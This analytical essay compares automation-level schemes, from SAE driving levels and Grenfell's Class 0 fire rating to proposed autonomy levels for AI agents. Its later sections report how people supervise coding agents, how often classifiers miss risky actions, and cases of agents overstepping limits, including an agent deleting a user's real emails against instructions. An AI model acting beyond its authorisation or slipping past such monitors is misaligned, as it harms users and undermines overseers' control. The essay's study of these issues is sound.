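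These figures leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they cannot show that Autopilot crashes more often than a person driving alone. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because its design combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that would operate in many situations. Autopilot's automatic steering switched off if a driver tried to adjust the steering, which could discourage drivers from taking part. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings, and NHTSA later opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

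Ford's BlueCruise had stronger checks. A camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the car allowed hands-free driving only on approved roads. Even so, BlueCruise was on during two fatal crashes in early 2024.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB's reconstruction found that the Ford's driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen and one looking at the road, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The glances were too short for him to recognise the hazard, but each one reset the timer for the next warning.

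In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking went through a 45 mph work zone at 72 mph and hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. She was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person stare at a phone in the same position, the driver-monitoring camera recorded that person as looking through the windscreen.

Neither crash isolates the effect of Level 2 automation. The stopped Honda's driver was also drunk, and a drunk, speeding driver might have crashed even without automation. However, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to the drivers' distraction in both crashes.

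Reported crash counts are little help in comparing manufacturers. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. But Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

### Whether Level 2 cars crash less

A better test compares similar cars with and without Level 2 features. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. She used police-reported crashes in 17 states involving Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

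The cars in the comparison group had crash-prevention features, such as automatic emergency braking or a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane. The table shows the crash rate of cars that also had Level 2 automation relative to that group, with 95% confidence intervals. A value below 1 means fewer crashes.

| Car and type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
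|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system, so better headlights or more careful buyers are more likely explanations. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways when it was the only such system on the car.

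The study doesn't show that Level 2 is harmful either. The BMW result is compatible with anything from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more. Cicchino did not know whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, and both companies have since changed their systems.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, initially reported early evidence from insurance data that Nissan's system was preventing crashes. Its 2021 analysis found no additional benefit beyond that of automatic braking. IIHS's president now describes partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

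Tesla says attentive drivers are safer with Autopilot than without it, and publishes lower crash rates for cars using it. Its figures mostly count crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar equipment. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police, and that Tesla doesn't learn of every severe crash.

The type of road matters even more. In 2021, interstate highways carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about three times as many crashes per mile. A system that did nothing, but was used only on interstates, would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes. Cicchino notes that when the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot moved closer together.

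She also cites two studies of General Motors' Super Cruise. One compared cars with and without it on motorways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. The other found less hard braking when Super Cruise was on than when a person drove in similar conditions. The second result is the most encouraging for Level 2, although hard braking is only an indirect measure of danger.

### What a better design can do

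Defenders of Level 2 can reply that a maker is free to do more than the definition requires. Koopman, who criticises how companies use the level, still thinks a safe Level 2 car is possible. It would monitor the driver's attention, not operate on unsuitable roads, and slow down and stop if the driver ignored its warnings. Its limits would also be obvious. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most red lights is more dangerous than one that never stops for them, because the driver of the second car knows they always have to brake.

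In 2024, IIHS tested how well 14 systems from nine brands kept drivers involved and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). When a test driver looked away and held a block the size of a phone, the best system, Lexus Teammate, gave a warning after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Three other systems took no emergency action however long the driver ignored them. But in each category at least one system did well, so carmakers already knew how to build each safeguard.

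The ratings measure how a system behaves in a test, not how often its users crash. Ford's systems met all the requirements for attention reminders and nearly met those for driver monitoring, although the car was rated poor overall. The driver in San Antonio kept glancing back at the road, unlike the driver in the reminder test, who kept looking away.

Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, has a stricter rule for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver in San Antonio looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so this rule would probably have triggered a warning. But he had already received two warnings in that time, and another might not have helped.

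A camera also can't detect what a driver is thinking. The NTSB cites research in which drivers noticed a hazard and still expected the car to deal with it. Inagaki raised a different problem for Level 3, where a camera can detect that the driver is looking away, but the driver is allowed to. If warnings fail at either level, switching off the automation leaves the driving to someone who isn't watching the road. A safe stop is better, so IIHS requires a car to start slowing within 35 seconds.

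Recent research suggests that monitoring is becoming more important. In a 2025 study that the NTSB describes, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same maker. In another 2025 study, drivers who were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel got one warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. Some systems encourage drivers to steer along with the automation. These systems centre the car in its lane less precisely, but the driver stays more involved.

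SAE has not filled this gap. In 2020 the NTSB asked it to work with NHTSA on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. NHTSA later told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, and in March 2026 the NTSB closed the request as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". SAE's separate committee on monitoring is a weaker excuse for setting no requirements in J3016 if no performance standard followed, though none of this shows that carmakers blocked the work. The technology was not the obstacle, because the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

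### Unsafe levels or unsafe designs

The evidence does not show that Level 2 is unsafe in itself. Supervising automation is hard, and people have died because drivers stopped doing it. But the best comparisons of crash rates show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm, and Level 2 designs differ too much to be judged as a group. IIHS, for example, tested two Level 2 systems available on the same car, the Lexus LS, and rated one acceptable and the other poor.

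The weaker claim, that meeting a level's definition is not enough to make a system safe, is well supported. Autopilot met the definition of Level 2, which does not require the system to monitor the driver, and NHTSA still found a safety defect.

There is less evidence on Level 3 because few such cars are on the road and most of the takeover research used simulators. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument is strongest against automation that switches off while nobody is driving. It doesn't rule out a system that keeps control until the driver takes over or the car has stopped safely.

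So the fifth premise should be that the intermediate levels include unsafe designs, not that every design in them is unsafe. The argument can still work, because a buyer who knows only that a car is Level 2 cannot tell whether its design is safe.

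## How a descriptive category becomes a permission

J3016 imposes no requirements, but its categories can still affect what a company may sell, because governments, customers and courts attach consequences to them.

A regulator can adopt the definitions. In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation replaced NHTSA's five levels with SAE's six in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The department called vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 "highly automated" and aimed most of the policy's guidance at them. The guidance was voluntary, but a company had to know its vehicle's SAE level to know how much of the guidance applied.

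A legal duty can also start at a particular level. California, for example, requires a testing permit starting at Level 3. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above, but not crashes with Level 1 cruise control. Some AI laws similarly impose duties once the computing used to train a model passes a set amount.

Buyers can enforce a category without any law, as Carlon found in states that had not adopted the electrical code. An insurer that set its prices by automation level would have much the same effect.

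Finally, a court can admit the text as evidence. Before the *Benavides* trial, the plaintiffs asked the judge to keep J3016 from the jury as unfairly prejudicial. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reports that she refused, so Tesla could cite J3016 to argue that the driver had to supervise the car.

### What a standard is worth in court

Tesla could use J3016 but could not win with it alone. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported US decisions about injuries and technology and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. Violating a standard is also rarely enough to make a company liable.

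The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no radios. Radios were not yet customary on tugboats, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The same rule applies to Tesla's comparison of Autopilot with other carmakers' systems, since a jury may decide that all the carmakers should have done more.

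In negligence cases, courts ask whether the company took reasonable care, and following a respected standard is some evidence that it did. In product liability cases, they often ask whether the product itself was defective, which makes the company's diligence less relevant. Most states admit standards as evidence in both kinds of case, but Pennsylvania does not let a manufacturer use them as a defence against strict liability claims, which require no proof of carelessness.

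A standard has more legal force when a legislature writes it into a safety law. Breaking such a law can establish negligence by itself, but obeying it seldom protects a company that should have done more. The main exception is preemption, in which federal law displaces claims under state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a federal safety standard blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag. J3016 is not a federal safety standard and has no such effect. European law gives some AI standards a stronger role by presuming that a system built to them meets the corresponding legal requirements.

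Some legal scholars want US juries to give private safety standards more weight, at least for driverless cars. NHTSA has no safety standards written specifically for automated driving, and jurors can't easily judge whether software handled a rare situation reasonably. A standard written by engineers would give them a benchmark. Giving standards more weight could also improve safety by encouraging carmakers to follow them. Carmakers' experts have helped write several such standards, but the companies have been reluctant to commit to them publicly. They would have more reason to commit if compliance gave them partial protection in court, especially from punitive damages, which are meant for reckless or malicious conduct. Tesla's $200 million in punitive damages suggests how much that protection could be worth.

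One objection is that industry engineers write most of the text of these standards, so a company could gain protection from a benchmark its own staff had set low. Jurors might also have to choose between several standards, with no independent certificate to show that the company had met any of them. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves respect largely because it reflects experience, and standards for a new technology have little experience to draw on.

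The proposal is reasonable for a standard that demands evidence of safety, as long as the other side can argue that the standard is too weak. It does not support using J3016 in this way, because a carmaker cannot fail to comply with J3016, and so its compliance is no evidence of care.

Courts also judge a product only after someone has been hurt, whereas designers, buyers and building inspectors have to decide beforehand and want a quick answer. In England, they could get one from a fire category called Class 0.

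### What Class 0 measured

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The tower was concrete, but a recent refurbishment had covered it with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains how official guidance came to treat a Class 0 surface as suitable for the outside of tall buildings.

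A product could qualify as Class 0 if it consisted of materials that barely burn. Otherwise it had to pass two tests:

- **Fire propagation.** A laboratory fixes a sample 225 mm square to a small furnace, heats the front for 20 minutes and measures the temperature of the gases in the chimney. It compares the result with that for a board that does not burn, and calculates an index. The limit for Class 0 was 12, with a separate limit of 6 for the early part of the test.
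- **Surface spread of flame.** The laboratory sets a longer sample at right angles to a hot panel and lights one corner. The flame must not travel more than 165 mm along the surface in ten minutes.

Both tests cover the edges of the sample. In the furnace, the aluminium can shield the polyethylene, which melts and flows away without catching fire. The chimney then stays cooler and the panel scores well, even though most of its thickness is combustible.

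The tests were designed mainly to measure how much the linings of indoor walls and ceilings help a small fire grow. They were not designed to show how a whole wall, with its insulation, gaps and joints, would behave with flames coming out of a window. The standard for the furnace test required each report to state that the results were not meant to be the only criterion for judging the hazard in use. An official who had worked on the guidance could not explain to the Inquiry why anyone had thought an indoor classification appropriate for outside walls.

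### From test result to rulebook

Class 0 entered the building regulations for England and Wales in 1965 with a much stricter definition. A panel with a combustible core could qualify only if at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) of non-combustible material covered any exposed face. A typical aluminium and polyethylene panel on sale in 1998 had skins of 0.5 mm, so it would have failed. The government dropped the thickness rule in 1972, and from 1976 a product could qualify under the same name by passing the two tests.

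In 1985 the government moved Class 0 out of the regulations and into guidance called Approved Document B. The regulations then required only that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations could cite compliance with the guidance as evidence in their favour, and failure to follow it counted against them.

This is close to how US courts treat private standards, as evidence and not as a full defence. But designers, contractors and inspectors came to treat the guidance as the rules themselves. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry suspected that a few did so cynically, to get the legal benefit whether or not the wall was safe, and that many more did so because they were comfortable with fixed rules. If a diagram specified Class 0 for the surface of a tall building and the panel was Class 0, further questions seemed unnecessary.

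Manufacturers encouraged this. Arconic made the Reynobond 55 PE panels used on Grenfell Tower. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, issued a certificate stating that the panel could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. By then Arconic had test results showing that the panel burned far worse when folded into a hanging tray, the form later used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The Inquiry concluded that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger from the market. Arconic denies misleading anyone.

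Some manufacturers used the label for products that did not meet its standard. In 2001 and 2002 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, tested 11 cladding products marketed as Class 0, and only four achieved it. Either the manufacturers had misdescribed their products or the test results varied from day to day, and a senior BRE scientist doubted the second explanation. Neither BRE nor the government told the manufacturers or reported them to trading standards officials.

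### Why a decade of warnings changed so little

The government had good reason to doubt Class 0 long before Grenfell. In April 1991 a fire at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block near Liverpool, spread up the full height of the building, behind and through its new plastic cladding. Everyone escaped. The panels were Class 0, but BRE's report blamed the lack of barriers in the gap behind them and did not discuss whether the panels could burn. The Inquiry thought it likely that the investigators had taken Class 0 to mean non-combustible. The government responded by strengthening the advice on barriers and asking for Class 0 on both sides of the panel.

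Raymond Connolly of BRE then built ten cladding systems on a test rig nine metres high. Eight used Class 0 plastic sheets, and the flames often reached the top. He reported in 1994 that the small tests did not reflect the hazard of a full-scale wall, but the guidance stayed the same.

In 1999 a fire at Garnock Court in Scotland killed one person and spread up nine storeys of plastic cladding. The panels were not Class 0. They scored 20.8 on the fire propagation index and burned so badly that BRE stopped testing them to protect its equipment. BRE told the local council, but its report to the government did not mention Class 0. The Inquiry thought someone had probably removed the references deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

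A parliamentary committee investigated after that fire and proposed that cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test as a whole system. The committee wrote that the government should not wait for a fire that killed many people before taking all reasonable steps. In 2000 the government added the full-scale test to its guidance, but only as an alternative to Class 0, so a manufacturer whose product might fail the full-scale test could still rely on the small-scale ones. Officials' briefing to the minister left out the committee's view that cladding should be non-combustible unless it had passed the full-scale test.

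The clearest warning came from BRE's 2001–2002 tests. One of the four products that really were Class 0 was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. In BRE's full-scale wall test, a system failed if the temperature rose by more than 600°C for 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. The panel failed within three minutes. After five, the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff had to put the fire out. BRE noted in its report that the panel had met Class 0 but was one of the worst performers in other tests, and that this "may require further consideration". Nobody published the results until after the Grenfell fire.

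No single motive explains these failures. BRE's scientists thought their job was to supply data and the government's was to decide what to do. The official who received the data thought BRE should explain what the data meant. He and a colleague also believed that putting such panels on a tall building was already illegal, because the wall would not adequately resist fire. They were probably right about the law, but their own guidance, which most builders were reading, appeared to allow the panels.

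The officials also relied on a caution in the guidance that combustible materials could be a risk in tall buildings even when the surface was Class 0. The 2006 edition kept a general caution but dropped the part about Class 0. According to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*, the Inquiry recommended that new guidance clearly warn that following it does not necessarily mean complying with the regulations. That would be an improvement, but the earlier caution had been in print for over a decade without stopping people from treating Class 0 as permission. J3016's statement that its levels are not ranks is even weaker because it does not mention danger.

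### Would the same products have been sold anyway?

A category caused a disaster only if someone would have decided differently had the category not existed or been defined another way. Its presence at every stage of the disaster is not enough to show this.

| Case | Did the category change a decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US government adopts SAE's levels, 2016 | Probably not | NHTSA's own scale already had a Level 3 at which the driver could stop watching the road |
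| California's testing permit | Yes | Tesla needed no permit for FSD at Level 2, but would have needed one at Level 3 |
| J3016 at the *Benavides* trial | Not decisively | The jury still gave Tesla a third of the blame |
| Investigation of Knowsley Heights | Probably | BRE apparently took Class 0 panels to be non-combustible and looked elsewhere for the cause |
| Choice of panels at Garnock Court | Unknown | The panels did not meet Class 0, but the buyer may have believed they did |

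The use of polyethylene-cored panels on tall English buildings is harder to classify. Builders had reasons for wanting cladding that were unrelated to Class 0. The panels at Knowsley Heights were meant to improve its appearance, save energy and keep out damp. Builders also used polyethylene-cored panels in countries that had no Class 0. Australian rules required the external walls of tall buildings to be non-combustible, but even a strict rule fails if nobody checks what is inside the panels. In 2014 a fire raced up a Melbourne apartment tower with polyethylene-cored panels.

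But in England the guidance accepted the panels' surface, so nobody had to get around a strict rule to use them. If the government had followed the parliamentary committee's advice in 2000, a designer who wanted the panels would have had to test the complete wall, and BRE's test suggests the wall would have failed. After Grenfell the government tested panels of this kind with two types of insulation, and both walls failed. The 1965 definition would also have excluded the panels, because their aluminium skins were too thin.

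It is less clear what would have happened with no category. Designers would have had only the general duty to build a wall that adequately resisted fire. Careful designers would have asked for evidence about the whole wall, but others might have accepted a salesman's word. So Class 0 made these panels much easier to approve than either stricter rule would have, though it probably did not create the demand for them.

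The government, not industry, defined Class 0, then loosened it and kept it after the warnings. An advisory group of building owners and construction firms helped choose which products BRE tested, so companies had some influence on the research, but there is no good evidence that they persuaded officials to keep Class 0. The manufacturers' worst conduct came later, in how they tested and sold their products.

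Grenfell is therefore evidence that people treat a category as approval, but not that companies wrote the category to suit themselves. It also differs from the driving levels because Approved Document B recommended Class 0 for a particular use, whereas SAE recommends no level for anything. For J3016 to do similar harm, someone else has to supply the recommendation, as a state does when it lets a company test any Level 2 car without asking how well the car keeps its driver attentive.

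## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Researchers and industry groups have recently proposed autonomy levels for AI agents, several modelled on J3016. Courts and regulators have had little time to attach consequences to these schemes, so there is still time to avoid some of the problems that appeared with Level 2 cars.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed one to study how people use agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Under this definition, a chatbot is an agent if it can send an email itself, but not if it only drafts the email for someone else to send.

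### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on what the user does. All three authors worked at the University of Washington, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay, so this taxonomy was not written by industry.

To separate autonomy from capability, they imagine five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and working environment. The user of each version wants a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

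| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, reads the sources and analyses the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises articles on request and completes lines of code. | The agent acts only when the user asks it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent then reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The user can edit the agent's work or take over any part of it |
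| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research, and asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. | The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses its own data. It stops when it needs a password or a decision on something important. | The user says beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
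| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and works around any obstacle. | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

A person has a say at both the consultant and approver levels, but the approver has much less influence. A consultant might tell the agent what kind of report would be useful, while an approver learns that the agent has picked a casual document with bullet points and can accept that or ask for alternatives.

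The approver level is the closest to an intermediate level of car automation, since the user's main job is to catch serious mistakes. Feng and colleagues recommend it for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to need approval.

Like SAE, they call their examples descriptive and say that more autonomy does not make a better agent. Others have begun to attach controls to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build in-house, adopts all five and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. That is sensible, but it gives a team that wants less paperwork a reason to label an observer-level agent as approver-level.

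### Levels borrowed from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's taxonomy to agents in 2025, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At their Level 4, the agent performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in others. At Level 5, it needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh is an academic at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, which develops agents.

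The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association whose corporate members include large cloud companies. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, the association's chief executive, Reavis (2026), suggested six levels and invited comments on whether they were worth developing. At Level 0 the AI only gives information. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 the AI acts alone within set limits, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and asks about anything beyond them. At Level 4 people only watch for problems. At Level 5 the AI can set its own goals, which Reavis considers inappropriate for businesses today.

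Reavis overstates what J3016 does. He writes that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand the driving levels, but carmakers told SAE in 2022 that consumers still confused Level 2 with higher levels. He also presents J3016 as a foundation for controls that grow stricter with autonomy, though it sets no such controls. He says that a Level 2 car doesn't need to meet the same standard of validation as a Level 4 car, but the fatal crashes of Level 2 cars are a good reason not to test them less. Even a security specialist who doesn't sell cars can therefore read a descriptive category as a statement about how much safety work a product needs.

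His own proposal is better on this point because it requires software to enforce each level. In his example, a policy that an agent may modify only development systems is meaningless if the agent also has access to live systems.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, has included a table of automation levels since 2022, ranging from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation. Most of these names match SAE's, and conditional automation likewise means that someone outside the system is ready to take over. The standard calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goals or intended use without outside control. The report-writing agent would therefore count as automated, not autonomous, even if its user were only an observer.

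### Reading the level from the code

Cihon and colleagues measure autonomy by inspecting the software that runs an agent. They separately grade what the agent can do, where it operates, how its parts interact, when it consults a person and how well people can monitor it. Inspection is cheaper and safer than a live test because it doesn't require running the agent.

Three of the five authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the framework they examined, AutoGen, began as a Microsoft project. Of ten applications built with AutoGen, seven received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, which describes agents that never consult the user. Because these results were unflattering, the companies' stake in AutoGen is a weak reason to distrust the method.

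Its reliability is a bigger concern. Three researchers graded each application, and the paper reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on what actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools.

Feng and colleagues propose testing behaviour instead. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent falls short of a required success rate, the evaluator tries again with a user who approves or rejects actions, and then with a more involved user, until the agent reaches that rate. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would use tests like this to issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or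 environment.

A certificate would provide the outside check that J3016 lacks. But the test makes an agent's autonomy level depend on its capability, which the measure was supposed to exclude. Suppose two agents buy supplies without ever asking permission. The competent one passes without help and counts as observer-level. The other fails, and if it then succeeds with a user's help, it gets a lower level even though it had the same freedom. A certifier would need to test separately whether the agent stops and asks when it should.

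### Medical orders and liability

In medicine, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels:

- **A0:** the system provides information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an action, such as an order, and carries it out once a person has authorised it for that case.
- **A3:** it carries out certain actions, within limits, without authorisation for each case.
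- **A4:** it manages care and adapts as it goes.

The paper assigns a level to each combination of task and action within a particular workflow, not to the product. The same system could be at A1 when it suggests a drug and at A2 when it prepares the prescription. Under the paper's scheme, greater autonomy is optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

Few of the schemes settle who answers for harm at the middle levels:

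| Scheme | Who assigns the level | What the level follows | Who answers at the middle levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The developer, subject to an outside certifier | Design, checked against behaviour | Not settled |
| Cihon and colleagues | Anyone who can inspect the code | Design | Not settled |
| Reavis | The organisation using the agent | Permission | Inside the organisation, the managers or review board that authorised it |
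| Liu and Liu | Whoever governs the workflow | Permission | A person authorises each action at A2, but not at A3 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Nobody in particular | What the system can do, and who is ready to take over | Not settled |

In *Levels of Autonomy*, Smakman and colleagues focus mainly on liability. They offer a preliminary taxonomy for agents and use the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. Under that Act, the government decides whether a car counts as self-driving, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The person behind the wheel can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on.

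The same approach would be harder to apply to an agent. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and an employer may have given it access to a payment system before an employee clicked "approve". The approver level also covers two different failures that the label alone doesn't distinguish. If the agent asked before deleting a database and the user agreed, the user shares the blame. If the agent wrongly judged the deletion too minor to mention, the user never had a chance to stop it.

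### How people supervise agents in use

Much of the best data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has used some of the data to justify less human approval, so some caution about the figures is warranted.

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accept nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might also approve 97% of them.

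But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may often want something different rather than think the plan is dangerous, but people evidently pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. On Reavis's scale, approving a plan gives the AI more autonomy than approving each action, yet the person approving the plan may supervise more closely.

Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't risking their own work, so developers protecting real projects might refuse more often.

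People also miss threats when they are looking for them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved every command. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, where people have less reason to stay alert.

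Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. In the August report, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions.

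Users keep more control over goals than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the typical user is somewhere between a collaborator and a consultant.

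An agent may strongly influence even the decisions that people make themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to evaluate a policy with an agent's help. At several points the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and the researchers randomly assigned which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But an autonomy level that records who made the final decision would miss most of the agent's influence.

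### Changing the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

In March the classifier did slightly worse on a small set of real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

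The new default moved many users roughly from Level 1 to Level 3 on Reavis's scale, without a committee vote or a change in definitions. Companies may therefore influence agents' autonomy more through product settings than through published levels. Anthropic's evidence suggests the change helped users who had been approving commands without reading them. The company also had a commercial reason to make the change, since customers on team and enterprise plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

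In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Here too, the company grading the AI's autonomy has a stake in the result. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

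### An agent that changes level during a task

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. The agent had followed the same procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that it began deleting messages from her much larger real inbox. The instruction to wait was apparently lost when the system condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

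Under the agent's permissions, Yue was in charge of every deletion, but in practice she was an observer, and the off-switch was in another room. The case may not be unusual. SmarterArticles also reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. A scheme based only on permission would record the autonomy level Yue intended, not how the agent actually behaved.

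An agent's level can also change by design. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Reavis suggests that an agent at Level 3 could drop to Level 1 when something looks wrong, and Liu and Liu provide for downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that made them acceptable no longer hold. These safeguards are useful, but they return control to a person when the task has become difficult, as a Level 3 car does. An accurate label would have to include the highest level the agent can reach and what makes its level change.

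### A user who approves everything

Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 25 dangerous requests a year. A user who catches 13.6% of them, as testers did in Anthropic's study, would approve about 22. A classifier that catches 89% would let about three through.

Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a user who approves an agent's requests without reading them is still an approver, because the level depends on the agent's design. Cihon and colleagues would reach a similar result by inspecting the code, where they could see that the agent always consults a person but not whether the person reads the question. SAE's driving automation levels likewise don't change when a driver is inattentive.

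If an agent's level is based on its design, a developer could use the record of 22 approvals to blame the user, even if the developer knew from its own data that people rarely read the requests. Liu and Liu are stricter and require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A hospital whose clinicians reflexively approved everything could not honestly claim to operate at A2, because their approval would not be informed. The hospital would have to measure how well they review requests, perhaps by inserting test cases as Anthropic did.

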